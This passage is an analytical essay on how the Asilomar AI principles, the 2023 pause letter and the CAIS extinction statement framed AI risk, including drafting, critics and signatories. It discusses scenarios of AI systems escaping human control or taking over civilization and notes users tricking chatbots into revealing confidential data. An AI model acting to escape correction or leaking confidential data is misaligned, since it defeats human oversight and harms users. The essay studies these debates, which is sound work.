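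The headings also make the largest harms appear to be the most distant ones, because FLI placed existential risk under "Longer-term Issues" and privacy under "Ethics and Values". Most of the people Conn interviewed about principle 21 took it to be about longer-term risks, but Weld did not. He contrasted Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's much more intelligent Go program, which could not hurt anyone. He concluded that the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and its power to act, and that narrow AI "foolishly deployed, could be catastrophic". The wording of principle 21 covers that kind of disaster, even though the principle is listed under "Longer-term Issues".

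### The drafting process

FLI said that the aim of the conference was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. According to the Future of Life Institute, the drafting went through these steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They reduced the long list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
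3. Before the conference, they surveyed the people who were coming and asked for improvements and additional principles. They then revised the list significantly.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and gave detailed feedback. They produced several new principles, better versions of existing ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the participants on every version of every principle, and kept only those with support from at least 90%.

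Lin compared the Asilomar principles to a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of earlier studies. He had seen sets of principles from Stanford University, the engineering association IEEE and the White House, and he signed partly because FLI was consolidating such efforts instead of starting again.

The account does not include any principle that failed the vote or the earlier wording of any that passed, so it is unclear whether principle 21 was originally worded more strongly or whether anyone proposed a principle about extinction. A confidentiality rule, which FLI jokingly called the "FrieNDA" after the non-disclosure agreement, bound participants, and the institute posted only the talks and slides it had approval to share. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious, but not what the participants argued about. The text of the principles has been stable since its release.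 Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, from the first weeks of 2017, reprints them with the same wording as FLI's page today.

Even without the rejected drafts, we can infer that a 90% threshold favors hedged wording. Suppose 100 people vote, and 15 of them believe that nobody will ever build human-level AI. If a principle states that advanced AI *will* transform life on Earth, those 15 vote against it and it fails with 85 votes. If it states only that advanced AI *could* do so, many of the 15 may accept it, which would be enough for it to pass. People who are sure the transformation will happen have little reason to object, since they also believe it could happen.

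The same logic applies to competing versions of a principle. The weak version tends to get more votes because sceptics will accept only that one, while people who favour a strong version will usually accept either. Some people, perhaps including Soares, reject a weak statement for being weak. But Soares's own wording, which included "enormous global accident risks", would probably have lost far more votes among people like Weld than it gained among people like him.

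The longer-term principles seem to be worded cautiously enough to pass such a vote. Principle 19 starts from the absence of consensus. Principles 20 and 22 both use "could", and principle 22 applies only to systems that meet its description. Principle 21 leaves the size of the response to each reader's own estimate of the risk. This suggests that the mention of existential risk survived because the principle did not say how large the risk was. That is an inference from the procedure and the final text, and the organisers have not said it themselves.

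Given the threshold, the vote is good evidence that at least nine in ten participants would accept a text that mentioned existential risk from AI, but poor evidence that they were worried about it. Signatures on the 2015 letter did not show this acceptance. The participants were also not a random sample of AI researchers, because the Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as invite-only.

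### Two critics

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and ethics, had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he explained why he would not sign the principles. Two of them are about transparency. Principle 7 says it should be possible to find out why an AI system has caused harm, and principle 8 says that a system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human can check. Hibbard found these helpful but "much too narrow".

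Hibbard's argument starts from principles 19 and 20. If AI could become immensely capable and transform life on Earth, he reasoned, then many of its actions will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. Someone who doesn't know that a system has affected them cannot ask why it did so. The public can therefore understand what is happening only if developers disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Hibbard was particularly worried about politics. He imagined people who learn to speak from intelligent machines as children and talk to them all day, while paying clients use those machines to shape their opinions. Humanity might then split into rival communities, each with extremely uniform opinions.

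Hibbard expected the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that governments could detect AI systems because they need huge amounts of data, computing power and electricity, and that data is harder to obtain than algorithms. The argument about detection is the stronger one, at least for the largest systems. The difficulty of obtaining data offers less protection, because anyone who already has enough, such as a hostile government, could use an algorithm dangerously. Neither argument is needed for his central point about principles 7 and 8, which is that they apply to particular events, a harm or a judgment, and wouldn't reveal a slow and general influence on what people think.

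FLI's closest thing to an answer is a general statement, quoted by Grebey, that the list was "by no means comprehensive" and "open to differing interpretations". Weld, who did sign, partly shared Hibbard's concern and wanted more discussion of explainable machine learning. He wanted systems that could justify a particular recommendation, such as a medical treatment. This asks for less than public disclosure of how every advanced system works and what it is for.

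In *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), Marcin Garbowski, of the philosophy faculty at the John Paul II Catholic University of Lublin, observed that the principles don't define terms such as "beneficial" and "common good", which philosophers have debated for centuries, or state which system of values they rely on. He proposed that their supporters define these terms, build a consistent set of values on them, adapt the law to those values and let independent institutions monitor the results. He thought the principles were a good starting point but could not secure a safe relationship between people and AI by themselves.

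Garbowski also believed the list contains an unstated philosophy. Principle 1 rejects "undirected intelligence", which reminded him of Aristotle's view that a thing is good when it fulfils its purpose. He argued that on this view a beneficial AI must be a tool under human control, and that its purpose must rest on values that are "ultimately metaphysical".

The first half of Garbowski's criticism is convincing. The second is less so, because principle 10 is about "highly autonomous" systems, and an engineer can build a machine for a purpose without believing that purposes exist in nature. Lin found a different philosophy in the same list. He thought principles 1 and 14 assumed consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results, because they refer to benefits and to helping "as many people as possible". But principle 11 refers to dignity and rights, which many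 philosophers regard as limits on the pursuit of good results. The list probably has no single underlying philosophy, because participants with different ethical views had to approve each principle. Precise definitions of the kind Garbowski wanted would have given more of them a reason to vote no.

### Official endorsement

Grebey counted 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 other people who endorsed the principles in the first weeks. His subheading suggested that with these guidelines "maybe artificial intelligence won't kill us all", another case of the press putting the worst outcome first. FLI set out no procedure for updating the list.

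In 2018 the California Legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy (California Legislature, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018). Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, led the effort. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to the legislation tracker Plural (*ACR 215*, 2018). The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which also calls the principles, the institute's own work, the most widely adopted effort of their kind. The resolution expresses support but places no duties on developers, so legislators could vote for it with little political risk.

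The Assembly adopted a nearly identical resolution in August 2023 by 74 votes to none. Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no step after the resolution's referral to a Senate committee nine days later, so the resolution does not seem to have passed the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis of it describes the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. Several of the principles are compatible with that aim, but none of the 23 mentions profits or companies.

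## Loss of control of civilization in the 2023 pause letter

FLI's Asilomar principles listed existential risk under "Longer-term Issues". Six years later, its pause letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The worst outcome it names is "loss of control of our civilization".

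The letter does not mention extinction, even in the footnotes of the PDF that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023. "Existential" appears only in the titles of cited works and the names of signatories' organisations. "Catastrophic" appears once, in a sentence about other technologies, and no sentence refers to anyone dying.

### Principle 20 as an accusation

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote cites twelve very different works in support, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the harms of large language models whose authors soon objected to the letter. Tegmark defended such citations in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence".

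The letter then quotes Asilomar principle 20, the call to plan for a "profound change" with "commensurate care and resources". It continues, "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". FLI was using advice that hundreds of researchers had accepted in 2017 to criticize what companies were doing in 2023.

A reader could accept the letter's advice and reject its complaint, because "commensurate" leaves open how much care is enough. OpenAI evidently thought it had been careful. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) that the company had worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months after training it. As evidence to the contrary, the letter cites an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control.

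The letter quotes principle 20, which refers to "profound change", rather than principle 21, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" and would have supported a warning more directly. Profound change can be good or bad, so principle 20 was easier to accept for readers who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe. FLI may have chosen it for that reason, but does not discuss the choice in its published answers about the letter.

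The letter also quotes OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

### The four questions

The letter sets out most of its stakes as four questions. The first is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" Anyone who relies on the news, including voters, would lose the ability to find out what is true. The word "untruth" extends the concern beyond deliberate persuasion to a chatbot's accidental errors. "Flood" makes the danger one of quantity, since false articles are nothing new but there could be so many that true ones become hard to find.

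The next question is about work: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Workers would lose their income and, as "the fulfilling ones" implies, a source of meaning. A generous government could replace the income but not the meaning. "All the jobs" includes those of the professors and executives who signed the letter.

The letter then asks whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Here humanity as a whole has something to lose, but "replace" is ambiguous. AI could replace people as cars replaced horses, which survived in smaller numbers with less to do, or as modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, who died out. Readers who fear extinction will find it in this question, but those who think the idea absurd can take the question to be about losing status and usefulness.

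The letter's last question is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It does not specify who or what would have control afterwards. AI systems that nobody can correct might have it, or a few companies, or no one, if competition pushed everybody towards an outcome that nobody wanted. The question also seems to assume that people control civilization now, although no person or institution directs all of it. People do have ways to correct mistakes, such as elections, courts, strikes and public argument, and the question makes most sense if it is about losing those.

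Questions commit signatories to less than assertions do. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will take control of civilization has to reject the sentence "AI will take control of our civilization", but can answer "no" to the letter's question, as can someone who puts the chance at 90%. This is because the question is about what is desirable, not what is likely. The word "could" in the Asilomar principles similarly reduced what signatories committed to.

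Asking whether to automate all the jobs still assumes that doing so is possible and that somebody can choose. The question about control also leaves out what people might gain by taking the risk. Some would accept a very small chance of losing control in return for cures for most diseases, so the answer is less obvious than the wording suggests.

Elsewhere the letter predicts harm outright, calling for institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". Its signatories therefore endorsed a prediction of these disruptions, but the letter raises the replacement of humanity only as a question.

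### Who decides

The pause letter follows its questions with the sentence "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This is a separate stake because it does not depend on how AI turns out. Even if a company automated all work and everyone became rich and contented, people would still have lost something if a handful of executives had made the choice for them. Such a company might satisfy Asilomar principle 23, which says that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, but the pause letter's objection would still apply.

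The letter's remedies are less democratic than its complaint. FLI first asks the laboratories to pause, and asks governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories can't do so quickly. During the pause, "AI labs and independent experts" would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Elected politicians have a larger role in a later paragraph on regulators, liability and public funding. The best defence of asking the laboratories first is that a company can stop a training run in a day, while a legislature may need years to pass a law.

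Some unelected tech leaders also signed the letter, including Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Mostaque was blunter than the letter, telling Wired that the makers of these systems had themselves called them a possible "existential threat to society and even humanity".

The letter puts the burden of proof on developers. It says that powerful systems should be built only once there is well-founded confidence that they will do good and that their risks will be "manageable". The protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials. As a precedent, a footnote cites principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which set a much weaker test, that AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Most people consider the risk of driving reasonable, for example, even though driving is not safe beyond a reasonable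 doubt.

The stricter test is easier to defend if civilization is at stake, because people could not correct the mistake after losing control. The letter partly allows for this by calling for more confidence as a system's potential effects grow.

### The promise of a flourishing future

The last paragraph begins, "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI." It describes an "AI summer" in which people "reap the rewards" of existing systems and society has time to adapt. The phrase reverses "AI winter", the field's name for periods when funding and interest collapsed. The letter ends by urging readers not to "rush unprepared into a fall", a pun on the American word for autumn.

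In 2015 FLI presented the benefits of AI as a reason to do research, but in 2023 it presented them as a reason why little would be lost by waiting. That holds only if existing systems can supply most of the benefits, which the letter doesn't argue. Aguirre (2024) does argue it in *The Pause Letter*, writing that there was "no reason to believe" that people needed vastly more powerful and opaque systems for better healthcare, scientific discovery and productivity. He preferred "narrow and controllable" systems built for specific problems. Anyone who thinks larger models would lead to cures sooner will disagree, and will see the deaths of patients in the meantime as a harm caused by the pause, which the letter doesn't mention.

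As precedents for a pause, the letter cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or other organisms more dangerous in order to study them. It says these had "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Apart from gain-of-function research, they are mainly moral dangers rather than threats of mass death, so the letter uses "catastrophic" loosely.

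### Six months, and the line about GPT-5

In its answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute gave two reasons for the length of the pause. It hoped that companies "currently racing each other" would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, and it thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It admitted that the new institutions proposed in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but thought a pause could help build the political will for them.

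These reasons explain why the pause was short, but not why it was six months rather than four or nine. They also conflict, because a pause too short to let a rival catch up may also be too short for competing companies to agree on protocols and test them.

Tegmark later said he hadn't expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models, according to The Guardian (2023). In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), he described the key goal as moving "the Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. He said researchers and executives had told him how anxious they were about existential risk, but feared others would ridicule them as Luddites.

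If that was the goal, FLI pursued it with a letter that never uses the term "existential risk". The omission may have helped, because a nervous researcher could sign a letter containing a question about machines that might replace us without having to defend a forecast that everyone would die. But Tegmark gave this account of the goal after companies had ignored the request for a pause, when he had good reason to stress the aim that had succeeded.

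Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the draft, gave an explanation closer in time that fits Tegmark's fairly well. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he says he signed "to alert the public" to the need to slow the acceleration of AI development, which came at the expense of ethics and precaution. He adds that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but changed his mind because progress had been unexpectedly fast.

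The letter's text changed at least once around its release. Wired quoted a version that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". OpenAI told the magazine it was not training GPT-5. On 29 March, Wired updated its article to say that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error, but did not identify the error. The reference to GPT-5 does not appear in FLI's PDF. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still objected to the reference in April. Gizmodo reported him saying that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and that the letter was "sort of silly" in this respect.

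The deletion did not change the stated stakes, but it made the request less concrete. The early version named a project that a company could stop, while the final one asked companies not to start or continue work that outsiders could not identify.

### Why early signatories signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with their university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in an online form. The interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves.

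Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one respondent put it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the prominent names gave the letter "a potential for public impact". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

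The interviewees' worries matched some of the letter's four questions better than others. Misinformation came up often. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand feared that democracies "can't handle that load of abuse", and John Edwards of Aston Business School imagined a society in which people could believe only what they heard face to face. Most interviewees also mentioned jobs, though usually in milder terms than the letter's. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, expected the largest transformation of work in history, but thought it would create new kinds of jobs as well as eliminate old ones.

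Few of them feared that machines would replace humanity. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful AI. Vardi thought that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with present dangers first.

The interviewees had different worries about control. Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University feared systems too complex for people to "understand and control". Reiner feared companies that were about to become more powerful than the largest states. Both worries fit the phrase "loss of control of our civilization", but better engineering might relieve only Saffiotti's.

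Interviewees also raised concerns with no clear counterpart in the letter, including users' attachment to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, and poor pay for workers who filter disturbing material. All the respondents were uneasy about the speed of AI development, so "out-of-control race" describes their shared concern better than any of the letter's four questions does. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expressed a similar concern to Wired when the letter came out. He was not personally worried about existential dangers, but wanted to see how people used and misused one model before companies raced to build the next.

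The study was a university course paper that was not peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased. Most of the replies date from late April and early May 2023, after weeks of public criticism, so some respondents may have expressed more reservations about the letter than they had when they signed. The results also provide little evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later. But even an unrepresentative sample can show that signing the letter did not imply a fear of extinction, and Stone's remarks, made before most of the criticism, support the same conclusion.

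### Complaints that the letter exaggerated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, answered the letter's questions one by one in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought that in each case the letter emphasized a speculative version of the problem over one already hurting people.

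On propaganda, they argued that false stories are easy to write but hard to spread. Language models that could write disinformation had been freely available for some time, but no prominent campaign had used them. They thought the greater danger was that people trust these systems too much. They cited CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

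They also doubted that AI would make all jobs obsolete. GPT-4 did well in law and medical examinations, but passing a test designed for people doesn't show that a system can do the job. They accused the letter of "criti-hype", criticism that makes a product seem more powerful than it is and so helps the companies that sell it. They expected power to shift from workers to companies, as when firms train image generators on artists' work without paying them. A pause would do nothing about systems already in use.

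In response to the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and control, they preferred to discuss security risks. Users had already tricked chatbots into revealing confidential details, and a hacked personal assistant could leak someone's data or shut down other systems. They also thought containing AI was unrealistic, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons and some could already run on a laptop. They wanted regulators to treat each application as a matter of product safety.

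The objection about exams is a good one, since the letter relies on the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Other parts of the critique overlap with the letter more than the critics acknowledge. CNET's errors are an example of the "untruth" the letter warned about, and the concern about a few companies holding power is close to the letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders. The letter also asked about nonhuman minds that might "eventually" exist, so the critics' evidence about GPT-4 and its contemporaries would not settle that question, even if they were right about those systems. Narayanan seems to have accepted this. He called the letter's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", according to Techdirt, but also wrote of "valid long-term concerns" that people had used to divert attention from present harms.

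Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work is cited in the letter, thought the letter tied the largest dangers too closely to very capable machines. She had studied how existing systems could affect decisions on climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to such complaints in general terms, without naming a critic. It argued that no natural law rules out AGI, said it assumed AGI was possible and "sooner than many expected", and conceded that it might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, it described dangers that don't depend on AGI. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. FLI also said that work on present harms was compatible with work on future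 systems. Its reply is a reasonable defence of asking about nonhuman minds, but it does not address the objection that spreading propaganda is harder than writing it.

### Yudkowsky's complaint that it understated

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. But the letter was about AI that competes with people, and he was worried about AI much smarter than people. If anyone built such a system under current conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

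He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI system care about people, and that a far more intelligent system that didn't care about them would use the world's resources for its own ends and win any conflict. Humanity could not learn from the failure, because nobody would be left to try again. Researchers had needed sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long, compared with six months for the proposed pause.

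The last step explains why Yudkowsky saw no value in a short pause, but it depends on the other steps. If researchers can learn to control powerful systems by practising on weaker ones, they need not make their first attempt with a superhuman system without relevant experience. He expected such practice to fall short, but the article gives few reasons for this beyond how little anyone understood about how these systems worked internally.

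Because Eliezer Yudkowsky named extinction as the stake, rather than loss of control, he could call for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such training. He later clarified that he meant the risk that another country might retaliate, not a nuclear first strike. If the alternative is extinction, even a nuclear war that leaves survivors is the smaller loss. The letter's phrase "loss of control of our civilization" could hardly justify such a risk, because it also covers futures in which everyone lives.

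FLI's answers to common questions do not mention Yudkowsky. Its admission that the necessary work would take more than six months, and the words "at least" in the letter, partly address his complaint about the remedy but not his complaint about the danger. Struckman and Kupiec report that Tegmark and FLI did see a significant existential risk in the way AI was developing, so the letter was probably milder than what some of its drafters believed. A version that satisfied Yudkowsky would almost certainly have lost the support of Stone and Vardi.

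### The stakes in FLI's later texts

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre restated the risks for FLI, this time as assertions. He again listed misinformation and added digital impersonation. He narrowed the loss of "all the jobs" to automation "condemning millions to economic disempowerment". He turned the letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders into a separate risk, "extreme concentration of power into the hands of a few unelected individuals". He also added the risk that terrorists might use AI to build biological and chemical weapons. His list ended with "many more" risks but did not include nonhuman minds that replace humanity. He called future systems "uncontrollable" but did not repeat the letter's phrase about loss of control of civilization.

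He also repeated the promise that humanity can enjoy "a flourishing future with AI", then added, "But first we must make it safe."

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, uses the word "extinction", which the pause letter avoided. After a sentence about the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, it lists concerns about superintelligence that range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to "even potential human extinction". Concerns about work and control appear in both documents, and "obsolescence" recalls the letter's fear of minds that might "obsolete" us. The statement leaves out propaganda and adds freedom, civil liberties, dignity and national security.

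The statement says only that the plans of AI companies have "raised concerns" about these outcomes, so a signatory can acknowledge that people fear extinction without claiming that it is likely. Its demand is much firmer than the pause letter's, because the prohibition it calls for has no end date. In 2025 FLI also made strong public support a condition for building superintelligence at all, whereas in 2023 it had objected to decisions by unelected executives but asked those executives to stop.

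## Extinction in the one-sentence statement of May 2023

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger. Two months later, on 30 May 2023, CAIS released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It has no footnotes and makes no demands of any particular company or government. Even so, at least one prominent signatory found that he had endorsed something he didn't believe.

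### The 22 words

People can mitigate a danger by making it less likely or, as seat belts do for crashes, less harmful. Extinction can't be made less harmful, because an event with survivors isn't extinction, so "mitigating" here has to mean making extinction less likely. Reducing the chance without eliminating it is enough, so someone who wants to lower it from 2% to 1% can sign the statement, as can someone who wants to ban the technology.

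The CAIS statement gives no probability, date or cause for "the risk of extinction from AI", but its signatories still accept that the risk exists, because the word "the" presupposes it. Someone who put the risk of extinction at zero could accept Asilomar principle 21, which only called for planning in proportion to expected impact, but could not consistently accept the CAIS statement.

The phrase "from AI" covers both an AI system that escapes human control and an obedient one that helps a terrorist design a pathogen. It also doesn't distinguish today's systems from later ones, although the Center for AI Safety's press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems".

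The statement calls for "a global priority", not the top one, so a government could rank poverty or war above AI and still comply. "Global" suggests that several countries should act, but the statement does not name anyone who should.

"Alongside" can mean that two risks deserve equal effort or that they are equally dangerous. The first meaning fits better because the statement compares priorities. Hendrycks took it that way in the press release, where he said AI needs "the same level of effort" as the world's work against nuclear war. But the headline above his remarks puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds more like a comparison of danger.

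Equal effort may also be a modest request, since Hendrycks said that pandemics, one of his two benchmarks, "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19".

The word "other" puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have never killed everyone, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, so in the strict sense both are mainly catastrophic risks, from which humanity could recover. Because the statement sets an extinction risk beside two lesser ones, some readers will conclude that AI is even worse than nuclear war, and others that "extinction" is a strong word for something about as bad.

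### What "extinction" adds and leaves out

People understand "extinction" without a definition, and those who disagree about what makes a future good can still agree that they don't want humanity to disappear. "Existential risk" has to be defined, and Bostrom's definition depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having.

"Extinction" also covers an outcome that Bostrom's term might not, in which machines replace every human being and then flourish. The statement doesn't contain the word "human", but readers all seem to have taken it to mean human extinction.

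In other respects, "extinction" covers much less. It leaves out a world in which people survive under AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off, which was the main fear in the pause letter, as well as a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone and a disaster that kills nine people in ten. Someone who worried only about these outcomes would have to sign for a related reason or not sign at all.

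CAIS did not distinguish between "extinction" and "existential risk". When it announced the statement, it hoped to bring "AI x-risk", the field's abbreviation for existential risk from AI, further into the Overton window. Neither Hendrycks nor the statement's originator, in their accounts of how it came about, explains why the sentence uses "extinction" instead of the wider term. The most likely reason is that newspapers could print "extinction" without defining it, but this is an inference.

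### Why CAIS used a single sentence

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, originated the statement. He later told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that he had "initiated a statement" about reducing the risk of extinction from AI. CAIS also credits him, and describes his idea as a one-sentence statement that would draw broader agreement than a longer letter.

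Hendrycks gave a similar reason on the day of the release. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for The New York Times that CAIS kept the text short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks or remedies. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks said, because that "dilutes the message". Each added claim gives someone a reason to refuse, as with the 90% threshold at Asilomar.

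The statement's other purpose was to make the subject respectable. Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his career, researchers had treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. In April 2023, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described a recent White House press conference at which a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter.

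The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the statement with a 78-word preamble, more than three times as long as the statement itself. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also noted this disproportion. CAIS wrote that people were already discussing many important and urgent risks from AI, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion".

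The preamble gives a second aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take such risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two researchers in the same laboratory both privately fear extinction, and each thinks the other would laugh. They might learn from an anonymous survey that a third of their field shares the fear, but not whether the other researcher does, which they can learn from a public list of names. Hendrycks believed the field was in roughly this position. He told Roose that people wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", whereas many would express concern in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

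If this was the aim, the names mattered more than the argument, and CAIS lost little by leaving the argument out. The explanation also dates from the day of the release, so it is better evidence of motive than Tegmark's later account of the pause letter.

It's hard to tell how much the statement changed what officials were willing to say. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities, which was a more sober answer than laughter but didn't mention extinction.

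Climate change is missing from the sentence, although "such as" means that pandemics and nuclear war are only examples. Neither Krueger nor Hendrycks explains the omission in these accounts. In the days after the release, readers on online forums made several guesses. One was that many people would refuse to rank AI with climate change. Another was that in the United States the comparison would provoke both the left, who might think it belittled climate change, and the right, who might conclude that AI risk was equally political. A third was that nuclear war and pandemics are better analogies because they can strike suddenly. All three are plausible, but nobody involved in the drafting has confirmed them. Any worry about offending climate campaigners might have been unnecessary, since the writer and activist Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed.

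### The signatory who didn't mean "extinction"

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement and was then surprised by the headlines. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he had understood the statement to say the same.

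He explained that a month before signing, he had given a talk about humanity becoming too powerful for its systems of government, in which he warned that new technologies could have "catastrophic consequences for society". When he read the CAIS sentence, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, and called that "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

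Schneier misread the sentence, but the mistake is easy to make. Half of the text compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which people don't usually expect to kill everyone, so it's natural to assume that AI is about as bad as they are. He and Hendrycks agreed that "alongside" meant equal effort but disagreed about what that effort was supposed to prevent. Schneier had a catastrophic risk in mind when he signed, although the sentence refers to extinction.

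The number of names under the statement is at best an upper limit on how many signatories thought extinction from AI was a real risk. Schneier's case alone can't show how far below that limit the true number is. Most people who discover that they have signed the wrong thing probably don't publish a post about it, but most of the other signatories may have read the sentence more carefully than he did. His post doesn't mention asking CAIS to remove his name, and the 2024 copy of the list still includes it.

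Schneier fits the preamble's description of people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". CAIS could fairly present him as one of them, but a journalist who wrote that he feared human extinction would be wrong.

### Who signed, and who had signed before

The Center for AI Safety called the signatories "a historic coalition". Roose reported more than 350 of them on the first day. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. None of them had backed the pause letter, which Roose noted "did not have many signatures from the leading A.I. labs".

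The two texts suggest that companies are more sensitive to demands than to alarming language. The pause letter asks laboratories to stop some of their most valuable work, though it never mentions extinction. The CAIS statement warns of extinction but asks the laboratories for nothing specific, so an executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without breaking a promise. The executives may also have preferred other remedies to a pause. A week before the statement's release, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

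Some signatories had a longer history with these texts. All three founders of DeepMind, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, signed the CAIS statement, as did Krakovna and Selman. Selman had played down the danger of an AI takeover in 2015 but accepted by 2017 that the risk was not zero, and signing the statement required accepting little more than that.

Dori-Hacohen, who had complained that the pause letter tied the largest dangers too closely to very capable machines, also signed the CAIS statement. The statement includes no mechanism for extinction, so it doesn't contradict her view. Mostaque signed both the pause letter and the CAIS statement.

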